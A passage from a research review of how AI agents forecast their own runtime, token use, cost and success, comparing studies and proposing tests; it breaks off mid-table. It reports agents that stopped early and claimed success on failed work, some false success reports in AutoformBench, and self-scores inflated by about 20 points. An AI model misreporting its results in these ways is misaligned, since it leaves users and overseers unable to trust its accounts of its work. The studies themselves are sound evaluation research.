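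The models forecast that they would be no faster than people on short tasks but about ten times faster on longer ones. The gap was much larger for the task of writing a new version of LuaJIT, a program that runs code in the Lua language. Fable 5 forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person, which is about two years of full-time work. Sol forecast 4 hours for itself and nearly 4,200 for a person. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, both models forecast that people would do better than agents.

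When the models explained their estimates for a person, they sometimes named the program's original author, but for their own runs they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. This looks like the inside view, but as with the students who said their thoughts aloud, the stated reasons may not show how the models reached their estimates.

### How well models estimate human time

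If agents base their forecasts on how long humans take, errors in those human durations could carry over. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of human time with independent evidence on two benchmarks. They gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a description of each task and reference examples of varying difficulty, and asked them to estimate how many minutes an expert would need.

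SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, which human annotators sorted by how long they thought a fix should take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Both models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer categories well. The categories are only a rough measure of task length because they are based on the annotators' judgment, not on measured working times.

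On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, the models ranked the tasks by duration roughly correctly but consistently overestimated how long they would take. Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with first-solve times from competitions, the times taken by the fastest team on each task. An accurate estimate for a typical expert should be longer, so part of the apparent overestimate may come from this choice of comparison.

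Liu and colleagues' own method did better on both benchmarks without reading the task descriptions. It infers a task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, then converts that difficulty into the time a person would need, using tasks that people have been timed on. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the first-solve time. The method can't forecast the time for a new task, though, because several models must attempt the task first.

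People also find it hard to estimate how long other people will take. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, reports that a finance professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, while the analysts who did the work needed more than 18. The estimate was about 31% too low, partly because following detailed scoring rules slowed the analysts down. That error is still much smaller than the typical error in AgentTime.

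### Do agents scale down from human durations?

The essay *coding agents sense of time* argues that coding agents simply repeat the human durations in their training text. In its opening example, Claude Code estimates that a feature will take three to four weeks, then builds it in eleven minutes. Such examples don't establish whether the model was estimating its own time or a human team's, because a request for a project plan doesn't specify who will do the work. Three to four weeks could be a reasonable estimate for a human team.

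The wording test rules out the simplest version of this idea. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko specified whose time they wanted, the models gave much shorter times for themselves. A more plausible version is that a model starts from a human duration and reduces it to allow for its own speed. Let H be the time a person really needs, H′ the model's estimate of that time, T the agent's runtime and F its forecast for itself. Then

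F/T = (H′/H) × (H/T) ÷ (H′/F)

The error in an agent's runtime forecast depends on the error in its estimate of how long a person would take, how many times faster than a person it actually is, and how many times faster it assumes it is. A forecast can therefore be too high because the agent overestimates human time, underestimates its speed relative to a person, or does both.

Sol's results give a rough example, although its bias and its assumed speed come from different sets of tasks. Sol's forecasts were about 3 times too high, and it assumed it was about 3 times faster than a person, so its estimates of human time would be about 9 times its own actual runtime. If those estimates were correct, Sol would be 9 times faster than people. If they were twice too high, it would be 4.5 times faster. Both values are compatible with METR's finding that agents are typically several times faster than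 people on tasks they complete, so that finding can't be used to tell which error made Sol's forecasts too high.

The wording test also rules out the possibility that the models simply divide human time by a fixed number, such as 4. They predicted that they would be no faster than people on short tasks, ten times faster on long ones and 500 times faster on LuaJIT, and that people would do better at desktop work. Their forecasts must therefore take some account of which kinds of work favour an agent.

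Models may instead have learned about their own work more directly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training data containing tool calls with timestamps could teach a model how long tools usually take. A model could also estimate how many tokens it will write and divide by an assumed speed. But agents tend to forecast too few tokens, so an agent that used this method and still overestimated its runtime would have to assume a speed far below its real one. AgentTime's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

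The agents had the same median forecast, 15 minutes, which makes it more likely that they rely on a shared source, such as how long tasks take humans, than that each has learned its own speed. This is weak evidence, because models that learned from similar agent records could also give similar forecasts.

A stronger test would compare the agent's forecast for itself, its estimate for a person and its measured runtime on each task. If agents only adjust human durations, their forecasts should not depend on runtime among tasks of the same kind with the same human estimate. If the forecasts are still higher for tasks that take the agent longer, they must reflect something about the agent's own work that the human estimates leave out, which would refute that explanation. The comparison has to stay within one kind of work, because the desktop tasks already suggest that the adjustment varies from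 one kind to another.

Researchers could also change the human duration directly, by telling one group of agents that a task took a skilled person two hours and another group that it took eight, with everything else the same. If agents forecast their own runtime by scaling down from human time, the second group's forecasts should be substantially longer. If the forecasts hardly differ, that explanation is probably wrong. A large difference would be less conclusive, because anchoring could have the same effect. Researchers could estimate how much of the difference was anchoring by showing a third group the same numbers described as something unrelated, such as the age of the project in hours.

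## Experiments in which agents forecast tokens and cost

Agents usually overestimate how many minutes they will need, but two experiments found that they underestimate how many tokens they will use.

### How much token use varies

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified four times, using the open harness OpenHands. The models were three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, all older than the three in AgentTime's main experiment.

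On average, the issue that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the issue that used the fewest. When the same model tried the same issue four times, its highest-usage run took about twice as many tokens as its lowest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. If repeated runs follow a normal distribution on a log scale, a twofold gap means that even a perfect forecast of an issue's typical token use would be off by a typical factor of about 1.3 for a single run.

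The time a person would need for a task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. The rank correlation between human annotators' time categories and the tokens used was 0.32. Of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

Models also used more tokens on the 100 issues that all eight failed to solve than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably tell when an issue is beyond them, so they keep exploring and retrying.

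### Forecasts made before the work starts

Bai and colleagues then asked the same agents to forecast their token use. Each agent could explore the project's code and run its existing tests but was told not to fix the issue. It then forecast its input and output tokens separately, with a breakdown by stage of the work. The instructions included a worked example in which an agent inspects another project and forecasts 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens.

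The forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens, which accounted for about 15% of the variance in actual output. Most models forecast output better than input. Chance differences between runs explain only part of the error, because the researchers averaged each issue's token use over four runs.

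All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would use. The error was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed in a narrow range even when actual use rose into the millions.

The numbers in the worked example might have anchored the forecasts and kept them low. To check this, Bai and colleagues removed the example and retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They chose these two because most of the other models didn't follow the instructions reliably without the example. The forecasts became even lower, and their correlations with actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had therefore helped, perhaps by showing the models roughly how large such numbers are.

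Forecasting can also be expensive, because the agent inspects the project first. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% of what the task did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost about a third. With two older versions of Claude Sonnet, forecasting a task's cost was more than twice as expensive as doing the task.

### Forecasts revised after every turn

An agent learns a lot about a task by working on it, so later forecasts could be better than the first. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this by asking for a new forecast after every turn, where a turn is one response from the model and the action it takes. Their method has four steps:

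1. An agent does a task with no budget constraint, and the researchers record every turn, its cost and the final result.
2. They show the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, with a summary of what it has used so far and a budget for the whole task.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound on what it still needs, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the task can't succeed within the budget.
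4. They repeat this with the record up to each later turn except the last, then compare every answer with what the rest of the run used and whether it succeeded.

Forecasts use tokens, so an agent that made them while working would add to the cost of its task. Replaying a finished run keeps the two costs separate.

For runs that succeeded, a range scores nothing if it misses the true remaining amount R. If it contains R, its score is

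1 − (upper bound − lower bound)/R

or zero if that is negative. Suppose a run used another 1,000 tokens. A forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, and a forecast of 900 to 1,050 scores 0.85. A range more than 1,000 tokens wide scores nothing even if it contains the right answer, and so does "impossible".

Lin and colleagues used four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the agent has a budget of 2,500 tokens to push boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, it has a budget of 3,500 tokens to answer questions by searching for several facts. The third is SWE-bench, the larger collection of software issues that SWE-bench Verified comes from. In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent runs a simulated electronics business for about five months and forecasts its use of money, time and storage space instead of tokens. Warehouse has no natural definition of success, so the researchers set cash targets and limits that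 half of the runs met.

The table gives the hit rate, which is the share of forecasts for successful runs whose range contained the true amount. The share of tasks the model completed is in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% (72%) | 23% (76%) | 46% (56%) | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% (69%) | 37% (71%) | 45% (52%) | 17% |
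| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% (69%) | 21% (54%) | 9% (39%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% (58%) | 21% (68%) | 36% (35%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% (33%) | 0% (35%) | 11% (7%) | 17% |

Only one of the 20 hit rates reached 50%. The agents were told to give the narrowest ranges that would still contain the true amount, but the instructions did not set a confidence level, so there is no exact target to compare these rates with. *TokenCast* asked agents for 90% ranges before they started, and those ranges contained 52.7% of outcomes. Software professionals' 90% ranges contained 60–70%.

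Models that completed more tasks were not much better at forecasting. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest hit rate. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one place as the link between success and hit rate and in another as the link between success and judging whether a task is feasible. The results in the table give a correlation of 0.44 between success rate and hit rate across the 15 combinations of model and environment that have a success rate. Without Qwen3-235B, which did badly at both, the correlation is close to zero.

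When a forecast range missed, it was usually too low, for all 20 combinations of model and environment and at every stage of the runs. Lin and colleagues counted how often forecasts were too low, not by how much, so their result can't be converted into a bias comparable to those for runtime.

Seeing more of the run did not always help. In Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at predicting whether a run would succeed when all its forecasts were scored than when only the first was. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B was worse when all its forecasts were scored.

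Models were also slow to flag runs that would eventually fail. In these runs, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when there were few tokens left to save. Stopping runs at the first "impossible" rating still saved some tokens overall.

### Comparing agents with simple outside predictions

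A forecast is worth paying for only if it beats a cheap calculation. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the middle of each range with a straight-line extrapolation:

remaining use = (use so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − use so far

Extrapolating from the average per turn, a business that has spent $200,000 after four of twelve turns will spend another $400,000. The agents' forecasts of storage space were usually more accurate than this calculation, especially early in the run. For money, the results were mixed, and extrapolation was often as good. The early advantage for storage may not require much skill, because the warehouse starts empty and an average over the first few turns is a poor guide to how full it will be later.

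Extrapolation works in Warehouse because the number of turns is fixed. The number of turns a coding agent will take isn't known in advance, which is a large part of why its token use is hard to forecast.

The simplest outside prediction before a task starts is the median token use of past tasks. It gives every new task the same forecast, as forecaster A did in the earlier example. *TokenCast* compared this median with the forecasts of six models on SWE-bench Verified. All six models' forecasts had a smaller average error than the median, by 12–22%. GPT-5.4's forecasts were off by 152,000 tokens on average, compared with 179,000 for the median. The agents' forecasts therefore contain some information about which tasks will use more tokens, but not a great deal.

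Once the work was under way, the agents' advantage over the median shrank to 2–13%, even though they could see what had happened so far. At that stage, a statistical model trained on records of past runs had errors 30–54% smaller than the median's, so the records contained useful evidence that the agents failed to use.

### Predicting cost from a cheap trial run

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) based predictions on a measurement of the new task itself. Kimi K3 worked on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three reasoning settings and different amounts of detail in the task descriptions, and ran each combination 15 times. A task cost between 3.6 and 6.5 times as much at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest. Shortening a full description to a brief account of what the user needs raised the cost by about 30%, though the increase varied from 13% on one task to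 115% on another.

The method uses four of the tasks to learn how much each setting and description raises or lowers the cost. It then runs the fifth task once at the lowest reasoning setting, which shows how expensive that task is in general. If the highest setting cost five times as much as the lowest on the other four tasks, and the trial run costs $0.11, the forecast for the highest setting is $0.55.

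| Trial runs | Total cost of trial runs | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% |

The first row overstates how much a trial run helps. Without a trial run, Smékal's formula sets the logarithm of the task's average cost to zero, which assumes that every new task costs about $1, but most of the tasks cost much less. A fairer comparison would use the average cost of the other four tasks. Judging by each task's median cost, that would give a median error of roughly 75%, still about twice the error with one trial run.

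Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trial run. Repeated runs under the same conditions typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.3. Averaging more trials reduces this error, but not the error that arises because a change of setting or description affects tasks differently.

With one trial run, the correlation between predicted and actual cost was 0.72, which Smékal contrasts with the 0.04 to 0.39 that Bai and colleagues found for agents' own forecasts. The comparison favours the trial run because its prediction comes after an agent has done the task, whereas the agents had to forecast before starting. Kimi K3 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs on every task, so a user who paid for a trial run would normally already have a working fix and not need a forecast. The method is more useful for jobs that a team repeats, or for deciding whether to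 try again at a higher setting. Smékal did not ask Kimi K3 for its own forecasts, so nobody has compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

Models differ in which kind of token accounts for most of the bill. Output made up 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51% of its cost. Bai and colleagues found that the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill was for text the model had already read in earlier requests. An agent that forecasts its output well and its input badly could therefore give a useful cost estimate for one model and a poor one for another.

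### Why agents overestimate minutes but underestimate tokens

In AgentTime, 63–83% of runtime forecasts were too high, while Bai et al. and Lin et al. found that token forecasts were mostly too low. These results are compatible because runtime depends on speed as well as the number of tokens. Suppose an agent forecasts 20 minutes and 15,000 output tokens for a run that takes 8 minutes and 30,000 tokens. If we ignore the time that tools take, its forecasts imply 12.5 tokens per second, but its real speed is 62.5. This leaves the question of why agents' forecasts would imply such slow work.

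Differences between the models probably don't explain the opposite errors, because GPT-5 made both. It overestimated its runtime in Garikaparthi's experiments and underestimated its tokens in those of Bai and colleagues. But the tasks were very different. Garikaparthi's longest GPT-5 agent run lasted 75 seconds, while fixing an issue in SWE-bench Verified can take millions of tokens. Compression could therefore explain GPT-5's results, but not easily AgentTime's, where forecasts rose almost in proportion to runtime.

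Whether a study asked for the total or the remainder doesn't explain the difference either. Bai and colleagues asked for the total, Lin and colleagues mainly asked for the remainder, and both found underestimation. In a pilot study on Sokoban and Search-R1, Lin and colleagues also asked for the total at the start, and all five models underestimated it more often than they overestimated it.

Failed runs probably explain some of the underestimation of tokens, since an agent that expects to succeed won't allow for a long series of failed repairs. But they can't explain why agents overestimate minutes, because AgentTime's runtimes also include failed runs and its forecasts were still too high.

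A better explanation for low forecasts of input tokens is that agents overlook how often they reread the same text. Suppose an agent makes 30 requests. The first contains 10,000 tokens, and each later request repeats the previous one and adds 2,000 tokens. The last request contains 68,000 tokens, but all 30 together contain 1.17 million. An agent that counted each piece of text only once would forecast 68,000, about a seventeenth of the true total. Doubling the number of requests to 60 would raise the total to 4.14 million, about three and a half times as much.

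Rereading adds much less to the runtime than to the token count, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the text. An agent could therefore overlook rereading and still forecast enough time. Forecasts were worst for input tokens and fell furthest short on the largest tasks, which is consistent with agents overlooking rereading. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also underestimated their output. Lin and colleagues left repeated text out of the token counts they showed agents on SWE-bench, and the forecasts were still too low. The forecasts in Warehouse were also too low, although they were not about tokens.

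Agents may overestimate minutes because they start from human durations and don't scale down enough. They probably have no similar starting point for tokens, which would explain why a worked example with realistic numbers helped. But the lack of a starting point should produce forecasts that are too high as well as too low, so it doesn't by itself explain why the token forecasts were too low.

One untested explanation for all these results is that agents expect too few steps but allow too much time for each. Like the students who planned their projects without thinking of problems, an agent may leave out failed tests and second attempts, which would make its token forecast too low. Its forecast in minutes could still be too high if it assumed a pace closer to a person's than to its own.

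Researchers could test this by asking the same agent, before each task, to forecast how many minutes, requests, output tokens and input tokens it will use, counting text it rereads as input. Each forecast should be made in a separate session so that one answer doesn't influence the next. They would then run the task several times and record all four quantities on each run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked only for minutes, and the token experiments did not ask for runtimes.

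If rereading is the main problem, agents should forecast requests and output tokens about right and underestimate only input tokens. If agents expect too few steps, they should underestimate requests and output tokens as well. If they also assume a human pace, they should overestimate minutes on the same runs, and telling them their measured speed should lower those forecasts, perhaps until they are too low. But if an agent's errors go in the same direction for minutes and tokens, the conflicting findings probably come from differences between the studies, such as the tasks they used.

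## Experiments in which agents forecast their own success

A forecast of runtime or cost covers one attempt, and the attempt may fail. Suppose each attempt takes t minutes, the user needs c minutes to check the result, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. A working result then takes

(t + c)/p

minutes on average. With a ten-minute runtime and a five-minute check, that is about 17 minutes if p is 90% and 50 minutes if p is 30%, and a perfect runtime forecast can't tell the user which to expect. The formula is optimistic for tasks the agent can't do at all, since no number of retries will help.

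The probability of success, p, also matters for deciding whether to use the agent. Suppose a user could do a job in 60 minutes or check the agent's version in 20, and would have to do the job themselves if the agent failed. Delegating takes the user 20 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average, which is less than 60 only if p is above one third.

Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. In later experiments, researchers asked models for the same kind of forecast about programming tasks, including some that take an agent many steps.

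### Forecasts before any attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. They showed a model one task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing later would be a very serious mistake. The same model then wrote the code in response to a separate prompt.

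Every model was overconfident, meaning that its average forecast was higher than the share of tasks it solved. The warning encouraged caution, so a neutral question might have produced even higher forecasts. Most models still had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts tended to be higher for tasks they solved than for tasks they failed.

More capable models were not generally better forecasters. Within the Claude family, models with higher scores on other benchmarks were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

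This experiment is only indirect evidence about agents, because each task needed one response and no tools. Barkan and colleagues also had to turn reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast.

### Forecasts after every tool call

To test agents, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. They ran ten setups of OpenAI and Claude models, some of which differed only in how much the model could reason. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per issue, a limit that rarely mattered. After each call, the agent saw how many calls it had used and estimated its chance of resolving the issue. It made one last forecast after submitting its fix. The researchers told agents in the instructions that they were judging the forecasts, not the fixes.

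Barkan and colleagues found that forecasts in most setups did not improve as the agents worked. They had expected improvement because an agent that has read the code and run some tests knows more than one that has just started. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call in only four setups: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

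The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the runs and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly in runs that eventually succeeded and slowly in runs that eventually failed. In a simplified example, every forecast starts at 70%. After ten calls, forecasts have reached 90% in the successful runs and 75% in the failing ones, so they separate the two groups well. After thirty calls, forecasts in the failing runs have also reached 90% and no longer distinguish the two groups.

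Several Sonnet models were significantly better again at distinguishing their successes from their failures when the final question asked them to reflect on the fix they had submitted. This suggests that their runs contained evidence of failure that the models had not used while working.

In a separate experiment, models could accept or decline paid contracts. Their decisions closely followed the probabilities they stated, which suggests that those probabilities are related to what guides their behaviour. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for the same tasks, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues (2025) that used trivia questions and hand-drawn illustrations. In that study, models typically discriminated between successes and failures about as well as people or better.

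### Forecasts before, during and after the work

A second experiment used harder tasks and newer models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model forecast whether the first would succeed.

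The second agent could read files but not change them or run the code. It made forecasts under three conditions:

- Before the work, it saw the task description and could explore the project.
- During the work, it saw the record of the run up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished fix and could explore the changed project.

The table gives the average forecast in each condition, with the AUROC in brackets.

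| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 27% |

Of the 15 average forecasts, only Claude Opus 4.5's at 75% of the steps was below the actual success rate. The user in the earlier example should delegate only if the chance of success is above one third. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts would have led that user to delegate nearly every task, although the model succeeded on only 22% of them.

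The Brier score measures these errors as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. On estimates made before the work, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.34 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77. On estimates made after the work, they scored 0.40, 0.36 and 0.65, respectively. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than any of these agents did at either point.

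Asking several models for forecasts would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

In a small test on 25 tasks, favouring their own work was not the main cause of models' overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's fixes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of fixes.

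### Why forecasts made with less information seemed better

For all three models, forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the later forecasts could draw on the finished fix. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix acts as an anchor. In their account, an agent has to consider how hard the task is before it starts, but pays less attention to that difficulty once it sees tidy code that appears to work.

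One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. After seeing the fix, it judged the logic sound and raised the forecast to 82%, but the fix failed. Instructions to look for bugs brought AUROC back to about the earlier level for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but not for GPT-5.2-Codex, which partly supports the explanation.

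The difference may be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude Opus 4.5's intervals, 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after, also overlap heavily. The intervals are wide because AUROC compares successes with failures, and each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks, so narrowing the intervals from about ±0.12 to ±0.03 would take about 1,600 tasks.

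All three models showed the same pattern, which Kaddour and colleagues consider suggestive. But if the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all favour the earlier forecasts by chance one time in eight. These comparisons were also not independent, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

It is also unclear what an AUROC of 0.62 means here. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) points out that forecasts made during runs can separate successes from failures for three unrelated reasons. The forecaster may know which tasks are easy, see that this attempt is going well, or be near the end of the run.

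The last of these can have a large effect. Hathidara recorded runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three simulated environments. Without special training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79 to 0.86, probably because successful runs end early, so most late steps belong to failing runs.

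Comparing runs at the same point, as Kaddour and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't separate the other two reasons. Separating them requires several attempts at each task, so that researchers can compare forecasts for successful and failed attempts at the same task. With a single attempt per task, a forecaster can reach an AUROC well above 0.5 by identifying only which tasks are hard. The forecasts made before the work started may mostly have reflected this difference in difficulty.

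### Whether confidence rises or falls during a run

In the two experiments on software issues, the agents' confidence generally changed in opposite directions as they worked. The Claude Sonnet agents that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident. In the later experiment, confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's.

Forecasts may depend on who makes them. The Sonnet agents forecast their own runs, and each new forecast followed many earlier ones in the same conversation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents have an incentive to justify actions they have already committed to. It also quotes a survey by Oh and colleagues that links a growing conversation to inflated confidence. The forecasters in the later experiment had made no such commitment and were told to look for signs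 of confusion.

An unfinished fix may also look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success was 17% when three quarters of the steps were done and 61% once it saw the finished fix. The outcomes were the same in both cases, so the low forecasts probably reflected missing code more than signs that the fix would fail. The two experiments also used different models and benchmarks, and the later one had harder tasks.

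Researchers could separate these explanations by asking both the working agent and a fresh copy of the same model for a forecast at the same point in each run. If the worker's confidence rose while the copy's fell, the forecaster's role would be the cause. If both rose or fell together, the cause would more likely be the models or the tasks.

Changes in confidence, whether up or down, predicted the outcome poorly for Claude models. The Sonnet models' AUROC fell late in their runs. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts dropped by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than of the failing ones. The agents in *BAGEN* were also slow to recognise runs that would fail. By contrast, most of the OpenAI models in the earlier experiment and Gemini 3 Pro in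 the later one got better at telling successful runs from failing ones as they worked.

### The scores agents give their own work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents score their own finished work in their early studies on ProgramBench, where agents rewrite a program from scratch. Each agent gave a score from 0 to 100 without access to the hidden tests, and the researchers compared it with the percentage of those tests that the program passed. These scores estimate the quality of the work rather than the probability of success.

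Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings correlated little with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, sometimes giving itself a mid-90s score for a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for each of two programs, which passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

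Opus 5 may be no more cautious in judging its work than the older models, despite the low scores it gave itself. Opus 4.8 passed an average of 65% of the tests and GPT-5.5 passed 61%, and both often scored themselves near 80. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put Opus 5's accuracy at 96.8%, which leaves it almost no room to overrate itself. An agent that gave itself about 85 every time would look overconfident with the older models' results and underconfident with Opus 5's.

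Opus 5 also overrated itself when its work was bad. When it and Sol tried to rewrite the PHP language, they guessed scores of around 70, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a surprising number of cases of a different kind of overconfidence, in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

The wording of the question may account for part of the error. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 5 and Sol "How well did you do?" without telling them that the score should match the percentage of hidden tests passed. An agent could reasonably have given itself 86 for a program with no known faults but some untested features.

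### Evidence from newer models

All the forecasts in the two experiments on software issues came from models released by the end of 2025. Only those models provide evidence that confidence rises or falls during a run, and that forecasts made before the work may better distinguish successes from failures. The evidence that agents are overconfident before they start work is more recent.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, and two small models. The tasks came from TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, two benchmarks in which agents use a command line. For each task, the model read the description and stated its chance of success before taking any action. It then attempted the task 32 times.

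| Model | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, mainly because it succeeded more often. On TBLite, the three agents' average forecasts differed by at most 9 percentage points, while their success rates differed by up to 31. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The agents in AgentTime made a similar error when they all gave a median forecast of 15 minutes despite working at different speeds.

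GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21. Always forecasting its average success rate of 73% would have earned a better score of 0.20 or lower, so even the best of these forecasters did not beat a constant forecast. Knowing that average requires having already measured the model on similar tasks.

The models were more useful when they judged finished attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the records of 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at the same task and asked it to choose the one most likely to have succeeded. On TBLite, a random choice would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. Knowing which tasks are hard could not have helped, since each choice was among attempts at the same task. But the judgments could still be far too generous. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes,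 though only one had succeeded.

Current agents also report success on work that has failed. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine frontier models chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

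An agent can have good reason to be confident because its tests passed, even when they missed a fault. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of coding agents' failed requests came after the tests available to the agent had all passed. The share ranged from 47% to 77% across ten models.

Agents can report very accurately whether they succeeded when they can run a check close to the one the grader uses. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Of 2,969 final reports from models including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and Fable 5, 2,959 correctly described the task as solved or unsolved, and the other ten falsely claimed success. The agents probably did so well because they could use Lean to check whether a proof was valid, while the hidden tests in programming tasks may cover cases that an agent never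 thought to check. The agents wrote these reports after the work, so the results don't show whether they could have predicted which tasks they would solve.

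## Experiments on elapsed time and working to a set time

An agent can learn from a finished task only if it finds out how long the task took. If it forecasts 15 minutes, finishes in 6 and believes it took 15, it has no reason to change its next forecast. Control over stopping also matters, because an agent that can end a run at a chosen minute could make a bad forecast come true by working or waiting until the forecast time.

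### Estimating how long a finished run took

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol, Astra and Fable 5.1 how long their own finished runs had taken. They used 23 AgentTime tasks: ten exam questions from GPQA Diamond, ten tasks from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and three command-line tasks from TUA-Bench. Each model answered twice under five conditions.

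| Condition | What the model could see | Tools |
|---|---|---|
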